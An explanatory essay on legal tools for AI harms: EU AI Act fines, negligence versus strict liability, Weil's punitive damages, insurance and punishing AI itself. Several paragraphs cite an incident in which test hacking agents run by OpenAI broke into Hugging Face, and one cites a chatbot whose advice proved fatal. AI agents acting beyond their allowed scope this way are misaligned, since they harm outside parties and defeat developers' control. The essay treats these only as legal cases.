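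The European limits matter only if someone imposes fines. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a released model and a more capable unreleased one, so OpenAI could dispute whether the Act covered the test.

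Most of these laws punish breaches of process. Article 101 allows fines for developers who intentionally or negligently fail to provide documents or correct information, refuse access to a model, ignore a measure the Commission has requested, or break the Act's other rules for these models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), those rules require measures against cyber risks and loss of human control in the most advanced models, so a developer with a badly built test environment might be in breach even if nothing escaped.

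Since August, the Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI. In the case of the man with chest pain, a company that left out this notice could owe 3% of its turnover, while one that displayed it above the fatal advice would have complied with that rule. His family would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law. The rules for high-risk systems might cover a chatbot sold as a medical device, but Xinhua reports that their start has been delayed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

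Some European rules do aim at what the AI produces. Gao reports that a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person depicted, was due to begin on 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added that ban. It also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for some systems, including those built by the company that made the underlying model. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about $1.8 million a day, more than California's maximum for a single violation.

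### Harm that no company could pay for

Punishing a breach of process can be sensible when the harm could be too large for any company to pay for. According to Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, people who may cause more harm than they can pay for treat any loss beyond their assets as if it were equal to their assets, so they take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. A start-up with ten cars is in this position if one of them kills somebody. Even the richest developers could be in the same position after an AI disaster, such as an attack that shut down hospitals and power supplies across a continent.

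Suppose a company has £20 billion in assets and its AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing £100 billion of harm. A precaution costing £15 million a year would halve that chance and prevent £50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking. But under strict liability the company can lose only its £20 billion. The precaution would cut its expected loss from £20 million a year to £10 million, which saves the company less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't take it.

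A negligence rule works better here, as Shavell found. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing. Spending £15 million then saves the company the whole £20 million, so it will take the precaution. This is an exception to the usual case for making companies pay for all the harm they cause. But the company would still refuse a £30 million precaution, although that too would be worth taking. The court would also have to know which precautions were reasonable, and developers usually know more about that than judges do.

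Penalizing the dangerous act avoids much of the difficulty. The company could never pay £100 billion after a disaster, but it could easily pay £25 million for running the system without the precaution. If the regulator were certain to detect the violation, that fine would be enough to deter it. A £1 million fine would not, which is a stronger criticism of California's and New York's limits than that they are small relative to companies' revenue.

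### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed another way to charge for disasters in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts themselves, a kind of risk Weil calls uninsurable. He would have courts collect the money earlier, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases where the harm an AI system did could easily have been far greater.

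Suppose a fault in an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would do £1 trillion of harm. The company could pay only £50 billion, leaving £950 billion unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is £95 million. Suppose the fault also has a one-in-ten chance of first causing a minor accident that does £2 million of harm. If a court would award the victim of that accident £2 million in compensation and £950 million in punitive damages, the expected punitive damages would also be £95 million. The company would then have the right financial incentive to find the fault before releasing the system, even though it could never pay for the whole disaster.

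The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of case Weil had in mind. Its direct costs were probably small compared with the harm that similar agents could do in a hospital network or a bank. California also warns in its complaint that a future incident could put at risk any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection.

The calculation depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the award should be £9.5 billion, and if it were 1 in 100,000, it should be £95 million. A jury would hear experts whose estimates differed by more than this factor of 100. Weil's defenders can reply that ignoring the risk amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is almost certainly wrong. A court could also choose a figure near the bottom of the credible range and still charge the company far more than ordinary compensation would.

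American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be lawful, and a punitive award of £950 million would be 475 times compensation of £2 million. Weil could point out that the Court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened as well as the harm that did. American courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would remove, probably by legislation.

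The incentives could go wrong too. A company facing £950 million for a visible minor accident and nothing for a disaster it can't survive might concentrate on preventing minor accidents. Unless the same repairs also prevented disasters, the company could end up with a system that rarely goes wrong in small ways but is as likely as ever to go wrong in a large one. It would also have a very strong reason to settle quietly with the first victim. And some disasters might happen without an earlier minor accident, and so without an earlier trial.

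Small developers raise the original problem again, since a start-up with £5 million can't pay £950 million either. Weil would therefore combine the damages he proposes with compulsory insurance.

### Insurance and rules in advance

Suppose the law made the company in the example of the £15 million precaution buy £50 billion of insurance. The premium would be at least £50 million a year without the precaution and about £25 million with it, so the precaution would save the company more than it cost. The insurer would also have a reason to send its own experts to inspect the tests. This all depends on the insurer being able to judge the risk, and there are no past claims for catastrophic AI harm to go by.

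Nuclear power shows how much compulsory insurance can cover. American reactor operators must each buy $500 million of cover, and after a larger accident they would all contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Above that, the law limits their liability and Congress would have to decide what to do. A shared pool gives companies a reason to watch one another, which could help among a handful of large AI developers. But $16 billion is less than a sixth of the £100 billion disaster, and nuclear insurers have had almost seventy years to study reactors.

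Rules that apply in advance don't depend on a company's ability to pay for harm. A regulator could require an outside inspection of the test environment before a company runs hacking agents in it, and could block the test if the environment fails. In an earlier article (1984), Shavell argued that safety regulation has the advantage over liability when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and that liability has the advantage when companies know more about the risks than the regulator. Advanced AI gives reasons for both, because companies couldn't pay for the worst outcomes but know far more about their own systems than officials do.

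This favours using both regulation and liability. Regulation can set a minimum that officials are able to check, such as isolation, monitoring and prompt reporting, while liability gives companies a reason to go further where only they can see the danger. A company that meets the minimum should still compensate people it harms, for the same reasons that a safe harbour is risky for self-driving cars. Because regulation can delay useful products, the heaviest duties should fall on systems and tests that could do extreme harm, not on a chatbot that answers questions about indigestion.

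### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch took seriously the idea that the law could punish an AI instead of a company. They focused on cases where an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no individual's fault explains it, perhaps because many people made small and reasonable contributions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might be an example, if OpenAI's precautions had been reasonable. A conviction would express the public's condemnation and recognise the victim's injury, and might make developers more careful because they would not want to lose a valuable system.

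Abbott and Sarch decided against punishing the AI itself. An AI has no money or liberty to lose, so someone else would have to fund any fine. Giving it its own assets and rights would create new problems, including making it easier for companies to shift blame onto it. They preferred modest changes to the law on people, such as creating offences for carelessly designing, testing or operating an AI, and naming a responsible person in advance, much like the nominated individual in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

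Most lawmakers have reached the same view with less hesitation. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying whether the most sophisticated robots could one day have the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea, partly because it would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, and the European Commission did not pursue it. Switching off or retraining a dangerous model is still useful, but it works like a car recall, by removing the fault.
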